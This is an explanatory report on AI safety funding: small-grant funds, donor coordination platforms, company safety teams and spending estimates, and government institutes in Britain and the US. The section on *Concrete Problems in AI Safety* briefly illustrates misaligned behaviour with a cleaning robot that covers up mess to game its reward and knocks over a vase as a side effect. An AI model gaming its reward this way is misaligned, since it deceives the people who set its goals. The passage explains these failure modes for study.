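Small grants take large foundations more staff time per dollar, because checking a $20,000 proposal can take nearly as long as checking one for $200,000. In figures from 2024 or earlier, the median AI safety grant was $257,000 at Open Philanthropy, $100,000 at SFF and $25,000 at the Long-Term Future Fund. Manifund, founded in 2023, also specialises in small grants, and made 234 in 2025, averaging about $26,000. Applicants post their proposals publicly, and its regrantors can approve a grant within days.

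JueYan Zhang, who used to manage investments at BlackRock, founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2023 to support urgent projects, such as efforts to influence a law before a vote. The fund raised about $30 million in its first three years.

Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, designs giving strategies for rich people who have no staff to investigate charities. By late 2023 it had directed a little more than $55 million to all causes. In 2025 it directed more than that to AI safety alone. Some of its clients might have given to AI safety anyway, so Longview's total may overstate how much new money it brought in.

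Schmidt Sciences funds university researchers, many of whom have no connection to effective altruism. In 2025 it made 27 grants, averaging $370,000, through a $10 million programme on the science of AI safety. These grants are large enough to pay for students and computing time, unlike many of those in the 2015 competition.

Macroscopic Ventures started in 2019 and has had two earlier names. It funded some subjects that few other funders covered, such as the welfare of AI systems. It also invests in companies.

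In autumn 2026 Macroscopic joined the Astralis Foundation in a call for work on "middle powers", countries other than the United States and China that can influence AI. Some make parts for AI chips, for example, and others could act as neutral inspectors under an international agreement. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, and promises a final decision within eight weeks.

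### The Long-Term Future Fund and its successor

The Long-Term Future Fund was the usual place to apply for a first grant in AI safety from 2017 until it closed in 2026. It made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. Many paid for independent research or career changes.

The fund was busiest around the time of the FTX collapse. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that it made 327 grants worth $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023, more than a third of its lifetime total. It accepted 37 per cent of applications and answered half of the applicants within 29 days.

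Open Philanthropy, the fund's largest donor, supplied about 40 per cent of its money in 2022, but the two organisations wanted to become more independent of each other. In 2023 Open Philanthropy began to match other people's donations, up to $3.5 million, instead of giving directly. By September the fund expected a shortfall of $450,000 a month, and few other donors could replace the money.

EA Funds, which ran the fund, explained that the fund's identity was too closely tied to the people who were leaving. The replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time team and a narrower scope. It will support work on biological and nuclear dangers only where they involve AI. Grants will usually be below $150,000.

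The new fund makes small grants for a different reason. It expects much more money to enter the field soon and thinks there are too few organisations to spend it well. Large grants usually go to established organisations, and new ones need small grants to get started. The fund thinks that whether a pilot project happens often depends on getting a first $25,000, and that more people would found organisations if they could rely on getting it. Like Open Philanthropy, it practises hits-based giving.

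This is a sensible use of small grants if the shortage of organisations is real, but the fund started with only about $1 million. At its predecessor's average grant size, that would pay for 23 grants.

### Lightcone Commons

Several donors often want the same project to succeed, but each would prefer the others to pay for it. A donor who waits may find the project already funded and can spend the money elsewhere, but if everyone waits, the project may get nothing.

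Lightcone Commons tries to solve this problem with a version of the S-process open to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year. Donors who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to their total budgets for the round (Habryka 2026, *Lightcone Commons*).

Suppose one donor has a budget of $10 million and wants a project to receive $100,000, while another has $5 million and wants it to receive $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, paying about $67,000 and $33,000. The second donor then pays the remaining $50,000. The second donor has half the budget but pays more in total, about $83,000, because that donor wanted the project to receive more.

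Donors can follow evaluators, choose projects themselves or do both, and nobody can veto a grant that someone else wants to make. Donors can withdraw until they approve the final list. They then have two months to pay, and Habryka bars anyone who misses that deadline from later rounds. Evaluators get 2 per cent of the money they direct and the platform charges 3 per cent, with discounts for large donors.

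The platform is also designed to avoid some of SFF's problems. Rounds are planned for every three months, applicants answer only four main questions, and evaluators can ignore subjects they know little about.

Tallinn offered $10 million for the first round on condition that others matched it. Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million, and two anonymous donors at least $5 million between them. The Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, both led by Caleb Parikh, offered about $2 million each. Tallinn and Moskovitz accounted for about three fifths of the money on the original list. Mowshowitz and Soares, who helped judge what to fund, had both been SFF recommenders in 2025.

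### Does the field depend less on one donor?

Somewhat, but the smaller funds are not the main reason. Coefficient Giving is expected to lose ground mainly to the OpenAI Foundation, while the combined share of the other funders in Manifund's table hardly changes:

| Source | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 69% | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0% | 13% |
| All others | 31% | 33% |

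Even the 33 per cent is optimistic, because Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis account for $400 million of the $602 million used to calculate it, and their figures are targets or upper limits. If these three gave half those amounts, the smaller funders' share would fall to 24 per cent.

Coefficient's share also doesn't show exactly how much the field depends on Moskovitz and Tuna, because other donors provided about a fifth of Coefficient's money across all causes in 2025. If that proportion holds for AI safety in 2026, the couple will give about $800 million through Coefficient. With Moskovitz's $29 million for SFF and up to $10 million for Lightcone Commons, their share of the field's funding would be about 45 per cent, down from 55 per cent in 2025 on the same assumption.

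Applicants for small grants have gained more independence than these percentages suggest, because one enthusiastic recommender or regrantor can be enough to get them funded. But having separate evaluators offers little protection if the money they allocate disappears. A large loss to Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune would reduce the money available for Coefficient, SFF's recent growth and part of Lightcone Commons at the same time.

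## What have the AI companies' safety teams and grants contributed?

AI companies pay for safety work out of their own budgets, so this part of the field does not depend on Moskovitz and Tuna or any other donor. DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain had between four and seven safety researchers at the end of 2016. By 2025 the leading companies had about 85 on a narrow count, and a broader count in 2026 came to about 370 people. The companies probably spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on this work, including computing power, and they give far less to outsiders.

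### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

In June 2016, six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Three of them, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, were friends of Holden Karnofsky whose technical advice had helped persuade him to make AI a priority. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) cites the paper as his early work on the risks of AI.

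The paper describes five ways in which a learning system could cause accidents, and illustrates them with a cleaning robot:

- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because going around it would take longer.
- **Reward hacking.** Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it covers the mess up.
- **Scalable oversight.** It should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a lost phone, and its owner has no time to approve every decision.
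- **Safe exploration.** It should experiment with ways of mopping, but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Changed surroundings.** It learns to clean an office, and the same habits are dangerous in a factory.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described five problems that a researcher at a company could study with ordinary machine learning tools, without first accepting that AI would one day surpass people. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism, MIRI's more mathematical programme was still the largest coherent research project in early 2017. The Centre wanted more senior AI researchers to take up the "Concrete Problems" agenda, and many of those who took it up worked at companies.

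In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early result on oversight. People picked the better of two attempts by an AI system at a task. A second model learned to predict their choices, and the system learned from that model's scores, so a modest number of human judgements could guide a lot of training. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, later helped turn language models into usable chatbots.

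That success makes the companies' contribution harder to assess. A company needs its models to follow instructions before it can sell them, so it would have paid for some of this research anyway. Some critics think such work may increase the danger, because it makes powerful AI useful sooner. The commercial value is less obvious for other company research, such as DeepMind's studies of systems that keep their skills in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal there.

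### Anthropic

Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its legal purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's strategy as a "race to the top", in which rivals will have to compete on safety too if a careful company succeeds commercially.

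Anthropic has published more safety research than its rivals in recent years. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) counts papers and similar work relevant to extreme risks, leaving out research on capabilities and the documentation that companies issue with new models:

| Year | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| 2024 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 5 |
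| 2025 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 2026, to May | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| **Total** | **46** | **40** | **28** | **9** |

Elon Musk's xAI and the French company Mistral had none. The table counts a short study the same as a major one, and it leaves out research that companies don't publish.

The same index casts doubt on the race to the top. It notes that Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause development on its own if its safety measures fall behind, and that it has arguably become the main driver of the race towards superintelligence. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened similar promises. Anthropic may have pushed its rivals both to publish more safety research and to build faster, but a count of papers or salaries measures only the effect on safety research.

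### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out, within four years, how to control AI much more capable than people. The team's leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had led the company's alignment research. Most of Leike's existing team joined, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

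The wording best fits a promise of a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had already secured by mid-2023, though some readers thought the team would get a fifth of all the computing power OpenAI used until 2027. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's computing capacity has tripled every year. At that rate, a fixed amount equal to 20 per cent of the total in July 2023 would be 7 per cent of the total a year later, 2 per cent after two years and 0.25 per cent after four. The promise may have been somewhat larger than this, since "secured" could include capacity that OpenAI had ordered but did not yet have.

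Even the smaller promise was worth about $380 million a year, by a crude estimate. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, at the end of 2025. If that capacity had tripled each year, it would have equaled about 109,000 H100s in mid-2023, and a fifth of that is about 22,000. Renting that many for a year at an assumed $2 per chip per hour gives the $380 million. The three large grantmakers with public grant lists gave AI safety about $80 million in all of 2023, so the promise would exceed their grants even if the estimate were four times too high.

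Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised computing power. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team ten months after announcing it. Leike said publicly that safety had taken second place to new products, and joined Anthropic the same month.

More safety researchers left OpenAI that summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had already left, told Fortune (2024) in August that the company was increasingly marginalising people who worked on the dangers of human-level AI. He traced the change partly to November 2023, when board members concerned with those dangers lost their seats after the attempt to dismiss Sam Altman. He admitted he had no access to what happened behind the scenes.

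OpenAI continued to do safety research. In 2026 it listed work on interpretability, on overseeing and controlling its models, and on automating alignment research, under two senior leaders. But OpenAI had promised the computing power to itself, so no outside funder or contract could hold it to the promise, whereas a nonprofit might hold a foundation to a signed grant agreement.

### How many people work on safety at the companies?

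In a survey for its index, the Future of Life Institute asked the companies for the name, purpose and approximate number of full-time staff of each technical safety team. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no staff numbers, and the published answers include no figure from Google DeepMind. Only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting around a model's restrictions.

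Outsiders therefore have to guess how many people work on safety at these companies. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that Anthropic has 40 technical safety staff, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5. Its author looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, and made an intuitive estimate for each company. One reader thought DeepMind's team had more than 40 people. Another noticed that the author had repeatedly raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the current count might be too low by 50 to 100 per cent.

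A newspaper count from the following spring is much higher. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) counted about 373 people working on safety among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of her column. OpenAI had about 200 of them, and xAI had two or three.

Hiring alone cannot explain the gap between the counts of 15 and 200 safety staff at OpenAI. The lower count covers people doing technical research on the dangers of advanced AI. The higher one may also include people who test new models, write policies or deal with abusive users, though Mentat complains that Olson's definition is unclear. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing a headcount for each of its teams.

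By a narrow count, the three largest AI companies employ about one in seven of the roughly 600 people doing technical AI safety work worldwide. Even if that count missed half of their safety staff, their share would be about one in four, and most technical safety researchers would still work at nonprofits, universities, government bodies and smaller firms.

### Estimating what the teams cost

Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI's risks, but nobody outside the company can turn that phrase into dollars. A common estimate starts from the number of staff instead:

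annual cost = safety staff × average salary × 2

As a rule of thumb, the formula doubles salaries to cover all other costs. Payroll taxes, health insurance and pensions typically add about 30 per cent to an employee's salary, and offices, travel and computing add more. According to the tax returns of two nonprofits, MIRI spent 1.6 times its wage bill in total and Redwood Research spent 3.3 times.

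In 2023 this method produced an estimate of $32 million a year, with a range of $19–54 million, for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Conjecture, a smaller London company. At a ratio of 2, that implies $16 million in salaries, enough for 80 people on $200,000 each. With the same salaries, Redwood's ratio would give $53 million, close to the top of the range.

The newer staff counts allow an update. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 95 people at the same four companies. Average pay is uncertain, so the table shows two illustrative salaries:

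| Staff count | $200,000 salary, × 2 | $500,000 salary, × 2 | $500,000 salary, × 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 (technical research, 2025) | $38m | $95m | $157m |
| 373 (broader count, 2026) | $149m | $373m | $615m |

The $500,000 columns are probably more accurate, because the companies compete for a small number of researchers and give many of them valuable shares as well as a salary. But some of the 373 people may do work that is not AI safety in the narrow sense, so the bottom row may overstate spending on reducing catastrophic risks. A reasonable estimate for the narrow field, before adjusting for computing, is $100–200 million a year.

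Computing costs could make the real figure much higher. The formula's multiplier comes from nonprofits, which rent modest amounts of computing power. A researcher at a frontier lab may train large models, or run thousands of tests on a model that outsiders cannot use. One per cent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 was equal to 17,000 H100s, which would cost about $300 million a year at $2 an hour each. That is more than the highest estimate for all 95 researchers in the table. Anthropic had the equivalent of over a million H100s, according to Epoch AI, so 1 per cent of its capacity would cost at least another $175 million a year.

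The companies don't publish the share of their computing power that goes to safety, and it would be hard to define, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests is both safety work and part of making the product. If the safety teams use 0.1 per cent of the total, computing adds less than $50 million to the cost of the two largest teams, but if they use 5 per cent, it adds more than $2 billion. Philanthropists gave about $508 million in 2025, counting Coefficient's own total, so the companies could be spending from a fifth of that amount to several times as much.

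### Money for outside researchers

In December 2023, five months before it dissolved the Superalignment team, OpenAI announced $10 million in Superalignment Fast Grants, open to university laboratories, graduate students, nonprofits and independent researchers. One topic was whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. To test this, researchers train the stronger model on the weaker model's imperfect answers and measure how much of its ability the stronger model retains. The experiment is an analogy for a future problem, in which people would have to supervise systems more capable than they are.

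OpenAI's fast grants made up 9 per cent of the AI safety grants counted for 2024, making it one of the field's largest grantmakers that year. By 2025 its share of the field's funding was much smaller, when philanthropic giving had grown and OpenAI had announced no successor to the grants on the same scale.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started the AI Safety Fund two months before the fast grants, with more than $10 million for outside research, mainly on ways to test models for dangerous abilities. Four philanthropic donors also contributed: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn. Without a breakdown by contributor, outsiders can't tell whether the companies paid for most of it.

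OpenAI has also committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, roughly a fifth of that British government fund. OpenAI's separate $2 million programme for research on AI and mental health, which counts as AI safety only in a broad sense, attracted more than 1,000 applications.

Google DeepMind may give more than these programmes suggest. The Future of Life Institute's index lists a DeepMind safety research fund that distributes $5–15 million a year, but it cites a third-party grants website rather than DeepMind, so the figure needs confirmation. The institute found no dedicated grant programme for outside safety research at Meta or xAI.

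These four programmes add up to about $30 million over three years, part of it from philanthropists. That total excludes the unconfirmed DeepMind fund and the companies' fellowships, whose overall budgets are not public. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, secured about the same amount from its supporters in 2025 alone.

Anthropic's Fellows Program pays outside researchers for four months and gives each a mentor from the company. The fellows work on subjects such as interpretability, AI control and the welfare of AI systems, and usually publish their results. OpenAI started a similar fellowship that runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Participants receive a stipend, technical support and access to OpenAI's models (Waters, 2026, *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research*). They are expected to produce a paper, a dataset or a test that others can use. Fellows in such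 programmes typically have no say over whether a company releases a product.

Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also mentor new researchers through MATS, a donor-funded training programme. This is valuable to donors because a grant can pay for a trainee's rent and computing much more easily than it can produce an experienced mentor.

Access to models also matters, and the companies limit it. OpenAI and Anthropic usually give outside researchers up to $1,000 in credits for their commercial models. Only a small number of chosen partners get deeper access, such as permission to test an unreleased model without its usual safeguards. DeepSeek and Alibaba have no grant programme for safety research, but researchers can download their models and examine the internal workings, which a grant from Anthropic or OpenAI often does not let them do.

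### Did the companies make AI safety respectable?

Open Philanthropy thought that leading AI companies could make AI safety a more credible field, and gave this as a reason for its 2017 grant to OpenAI. A young researcher who took up AI safety in 2014 had few possible employers besides MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. A few years later, the same person could work on it at DeepMind, alongside some of the world's best-known AI scientists. When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced its Superalignment team, it said that superintelligent AI could lead to human extinction, an idea that a donor might once have dismissed as science fiction.

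The growth of the field fits this account. More than three quarters of the technical safety groups listed in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* were founded in 2021 or later. But the list omits many groups that have closed, so it understates earlier activity. AI also improved rapidly after 2020, and Open Philanthropy and Tallinn were already funding new organisations. The companies' safety teams probably helped persuade some donors, but the timing doesn't show how much they influenced donors compared with the technology the companies were building.

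Company safety teams made the field more respectable, but they did not convince every prominent AI researcher. Google Brain co-founder Andrew Ng, Stanford's Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, were still sceptical of the safety community's warnings in 2024, years after Google and OpenAI had hired their first safety researchers.

### Jobs and salaries

Jobs at AI companies prolonged the effect of donors' early grants. When the grants from Musk's 2015 competition ran out, the people trained on them could find work at these companies, among other employers. Paul Christiano, who won one of the grants and co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, was working at OpenAI by 2017, where he led the early work on learning from human feedback.

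Donors who pay for training also pay for part of the AI companies' recruitment. This is a reasonable use of charity if the new employees make a frontier lab's models safer and the lab would not have trained them itself. It is harder to justify now that the labs can easily afford their own training programmes. Anthropic and OpenAI cover some of the cost through their fellowships, but these also let each company see promising people before its rivals do.

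The companies hired experienced researchers as well as trainees, including several from MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. The Centre for Effective Altruism's own figures suggest that such a move typically raised a researcher's cost by less than the tenfold increase it thought possible. MIRI spent $1.75 million in 2016 and had seven research fellows, so each fellow cost $250,000 with all other spending included, not far below the $300,000 the centre assumed for a company researcher. The cost would have risen tenfold only for people who had been living on very little.

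The gap has probably widened since, because companies now compete for safety researchers with high pay and access to computing power, according to Waters. They also compete on reputation. Lazzaro (2024) suggested in May 2024 that growing distrust of OpenAI might be helping Anthropic attract staff.

Nonprofits that compete with AI companies to keep their researchers need more money for the same work. Suppose a nonprofit pays 20 researchers $150,000 each and spends another $3 million on everything else, for a total of $6 million. If it doubles salaries, its budget rises to $9 million. A tally of grants would then show 50 per cent more AI safety funding for the organisation, even though it has hired no more researchers.

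Coefficient Giving has responded to this pressure by encouraging applicants to ask for competitive salaries. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put Redwood Research's technical staff at about ten, so Coefficient's 2026 grant to the group would come to about $3.5 million a person each year if its staff stayed the same size. Much of the money will presumably go to new staff and computing, and Coefficient has not said how much is for higher pay. The grant shows that a donor is now willing to pay for research on terms closer to a company's, but it does not show how much the companies raised the price.

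People also leave the companies for nonprofits. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center. Its team for testing AI models for dangerous abilities became METR, a separate nonprofit with about 31 technical staff by 2025. Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that forecasts AI development. Coefficient's Project Tailwind is looking for more such founders inside the companies. These people have experience with frontier models that they could hardly have gained at a nonprofit, but a donor who wants to hire them has to compete with the salary, and often the shares, they would give up.

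## What have governments spent, and how does their money relate to philanthropy?

Governments began to fund AI safety on a large scale in 2023, later than donors and companies. Britain first promised £100 million (about $125 million at the time), more than the three large grantmakers with public grant lists gave that year. Philanthropic funding has since grown much faster. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit $1 billion in 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute has a research budget of about $80 million for 2026–27, and its American counterpart gets $10 million a year.

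### From a British taskforce to the AI Security Institute

In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the British government announced £100 million in start-up money for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large AI models that developers can adapt to many uses. Ministers also wanted the taskforce to strengthen Britain's AI industry and try out the technology in public services, so they did not promise all of the £100 million for AI safety.

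That November, Britain hosted the first intergovernmental summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration saying that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The government also turned the taskforce into an AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that governments could not make effective policy on AI until they understood it better. The institute would test advanced models and do research, but not regulate companies.

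In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute's research probably changed less than the new name suggests. Security had been part of its job from the start, and five months after the renaming it launched a large fund for alignment research.

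The institute's research budget fell from £69 million in 2025–26 to £60 million in 2026–27, according to a budget memorandum by DSIT (2026), the science and technology ministry that houses it. The ministry gave the figure to a parliamentary committee as background, not as a firm commitment. The figure covers only research and development, so the institute's full cost may be higher.

The cut may not last. In October 2026 the government promised the institute an additional £120 million, which Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts to $161 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for the money. Assuming the £60 million research budget continued, the new money would raise it to about £100 million a year if spread over the three financial years to 2029–30, or triple it if spent in a single year.

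The institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and grown to over 100 technical staff by July, when DSIT (2026) published its annual report. It had also secured agreements with the major frontier developers for access to their models, which donors can rarely buy. A government body can also work with the intelligence services on subjects such as biological weapons, where a charity could not see the secret information involved.

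The institute also gives grants. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million programme that offers up to £200,000 per project, enough for at least 25 projects. The programme covers subjects including preventing misuse and protecting critical systems from failure. The maximum grant is close to Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant in 2024 or earlier, so a university group could apply to either funder for a project of about the same size.

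### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is the institute's largest joint venture with private funders. It started in July 2025 with more than £15 million, according to the AI Security Institute, and new backers helped to add £12 million in February 2026. They come from every part of the field:

| Type of backer | Examples |
|---|---|
| Public bodies | AI Security Institute, UK Research and Innovation, the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes |
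| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services |
| Private foundations and funds | Schmidt Sciences, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund |

OpenAI's £5.6 million made up nearly half of the new money. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* also announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, and a second round to follow.

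Researchers can request up to £1 million from the Alignment Project. By its own account, the first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000 each. That total equals the whole sum announced in February, so the second round presumably depends on new contributions.

The AI Security Institute oversees project selection and arranges computing power and mentors. OpenAI has said that its contribution will not influence selection and will only allow the fund to support more of the teams that pass review, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. That assurance comes from OpenAI itself, but it is fairly credible because OpenAI supplied only about a fifth of the money and a public body runs the review.

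Joining such a fund saves a foundation the cost of employing its own staff to assess applications from eight countries, and the government's involvement may reassure universities that have never dealt with an AI safety donor. But the foundation gives up control over which projects win, and it is harder to tell whether its gift led the government to spend more or allowed it to spend less.

A newer British project relies even more on the companies. The October package included £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic promised up to £200 million in credits for their models, valued at the companies' own prices. The lab's public funding alone exceeds the AI Security Institute's research budget for the year.

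### NIST and the American centre

In the United States, the work began at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. In January 2023 NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that Congress had requested. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital that buys an AI system for reading X-rays, for example, would make someone responsible for it, work out whom its mistakes could harm, measure how often it makes mistakes for different groups of patients, and decide whether to fix it, restrict it or stop using it.

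The framework applies to every kind of AI, so most of its uses count as AI safety only in the broad sense. Advanced models became a separate task for NIST in November 2023, when the Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute within the agency. Leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the institute.

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI". NIST adopted the term too. Its web page *Super intelligence*, last updated in September 2026, describes the agency's work in the field as research, testing, standards and the spread of good practice.

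The centre has very little money for that role. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution would fund the centre at that level for 16 years.

Politicians from both parties want to raise the amount. In June 2026 the science committee of the House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill to give the centre a permanent legal basis and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately, and it could appropriate less than the bill authorises.

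The centre also lacked stable leadership in 2026. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days (Associated Press, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST became acting director (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). By November the centre still had no permanent director. It had also stopped publishing its test results, and members of Congress had been asking why since August.

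Meanwhile, the White House was taking more control of the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary.

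Critics fear that the White House could change or hide findings that embarrass AI companies. Supporters think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen. The centre has a role in the administration's plan for testing frontier models before release, so its advice may have more influence inside government even if outsiders see less of it. Donors and independent researchers would then learn little from the taxpayer-funded testing programme.

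### How other governments compare

Several other governments opened institutes after the Bletchley summit. Where official figures give an annual budget, or a sum that can be spread over several years, they are small:

| Institute | Annual budget | In US dollars | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £60m | about $80m | Research plan for 2026–27 |
| US centre (CAISSI) | up to $10m | up to $10m | Congress's appropriation for 2026 |
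| Singapore AI Safety Institute | S$10m | about $8m | S$50m promised in 2022, assuming five years |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$10m | about $7m | C$50m over five years, from the 2024 federal budget |

The Singaporean figure is the least comparable. The government promised that money to a university research centre, the Digital Trust Centre, two years before making it the country's AI safety institute, and the centre also works on subjects such as privacy.

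Japan's institute belongs to a public agency for information technology and works with several ministries, so its cost is hard to separate from theirs. The European Union's AI Office is part of the European Commission and draws on more than one Commission budget. Unlike the other bodies, it enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models and can demand information from the companies that make them, so much of its spending goes to regulation, which a donor could not take over.

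The four budgets in the table add up to about $105 million a year. That is about a fifth of what philanthropists gave in 2025 and 6 per cent of what they expect to give in 2026. The full government total is higher, because the table leaves out Japan, the European Union and nearly all university research.

Some of that research is hard to classify. In 2022, Britain's main research funder announced £117 million for doctoral training in AI, with responsible and trustworthy AI as one priority alongside health, farming, defence and others. Counting the whole programme would more than double the British figure, at least for that year, but most of its students may never work on catastrophic risks. Leaving it out would ignore those who later do.

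### The National Science Foundation's safety programme

The clearest American example of joint funding is a programme on the safety of learning systems, which the National Science Foundation (NSF) opened to American universities and nonprofits in 2023. The NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy.

Researchers usually test a learning system on a fixed set of examples. The NSF argued that such tests offer limited assurance about systems that face unprecedented conditions in settings where mistakes have serious consequences. It asked for better ways to monitor systems for "unknown unknowns", and for interpretability research that could find bad behaviour that testing from the outside would miss. AI safety donors had already been funding interpretability research for several years.

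Open Philanthropy's $5 million gift may have added anywhere from nothing to $20 million to AI safety spending, and the totals don't show how much. If the NSF would otherwise have spent its $15 million on other subjects, the gift added $20 million. If the NSF had planned to spend $15 million on AI safety anyway, the gift added only its own $5 million. It added nothing if the NSF had planned to spend the full $20 million and used the gift in place of $5 million of its own money.

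The programme was small for the NSF, which spends about $1 billion a year on computer science, but large for AI safety, where its $10 million for 2024 was 9 per cent of the grants counted for that year. The programme also let Open Philanthropy reach people who might never have applied to a private foundation, because computer science professors already know how to apply to the NSF and their universities value its grants.

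Small grants and long proposals put some academics off Elon Musk's 2015 competition. A large public programme offers bigger grants but still requires long proposals. The agency's academic reviewers choose the projects, and they may prefer ones close to existing research. This is partly an advantage for a donor who wants to make AI safety an ordinary part of computer science.

The US government also funds AI safety outside the centre at NIST, through the NSF's newer AI Forge programme. Seven AI Forge teams, at about $1.5 million each, would together receive more than Congress gives the centre in a year.

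### From donor-funded groups to government

Donors had paid for much of the expertise that governments needed in 2023. Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington since 2019, and several donors supported training programmes and groups that tested models. In its first months, the British taskforce partnered with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had supported, and ARC Evals, the team that later became METR. Government could hire experienced evaluators at once because donors had funded their work when few others were paying for it.

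Some researchers moved into the government institutes. Paul Christiano, who had won one of the 2015 grants, became head of AI safety at the US institute in April 2024. Jade Leung worked on AI governance at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and then at OpenAI before she joined the British institute. The government made her the institute's vice-chair in September 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

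Donor-funded groups supplied some of the institutes' senior staff, but these examples don't show how many. Leung and Christiano had also both worked at OpenAI, so their experience did not come only from philanthropically funded work. Other staff came directly from universities, companies and the civil service. A count of previous employers would show how much the institutes depend on donors' earlier spending, and whether critics who complain about donor-paid staff in government are describing a few prominent cases or a common practice.

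Berger wants this route to continue. He told Smith that philanthropy can build infrastructure and technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators could later hire the people involved. On this view, a training grant still succeeds if the trainee leaves for government, though a donor trying to build up one nonprofit would see the departure as a loss.

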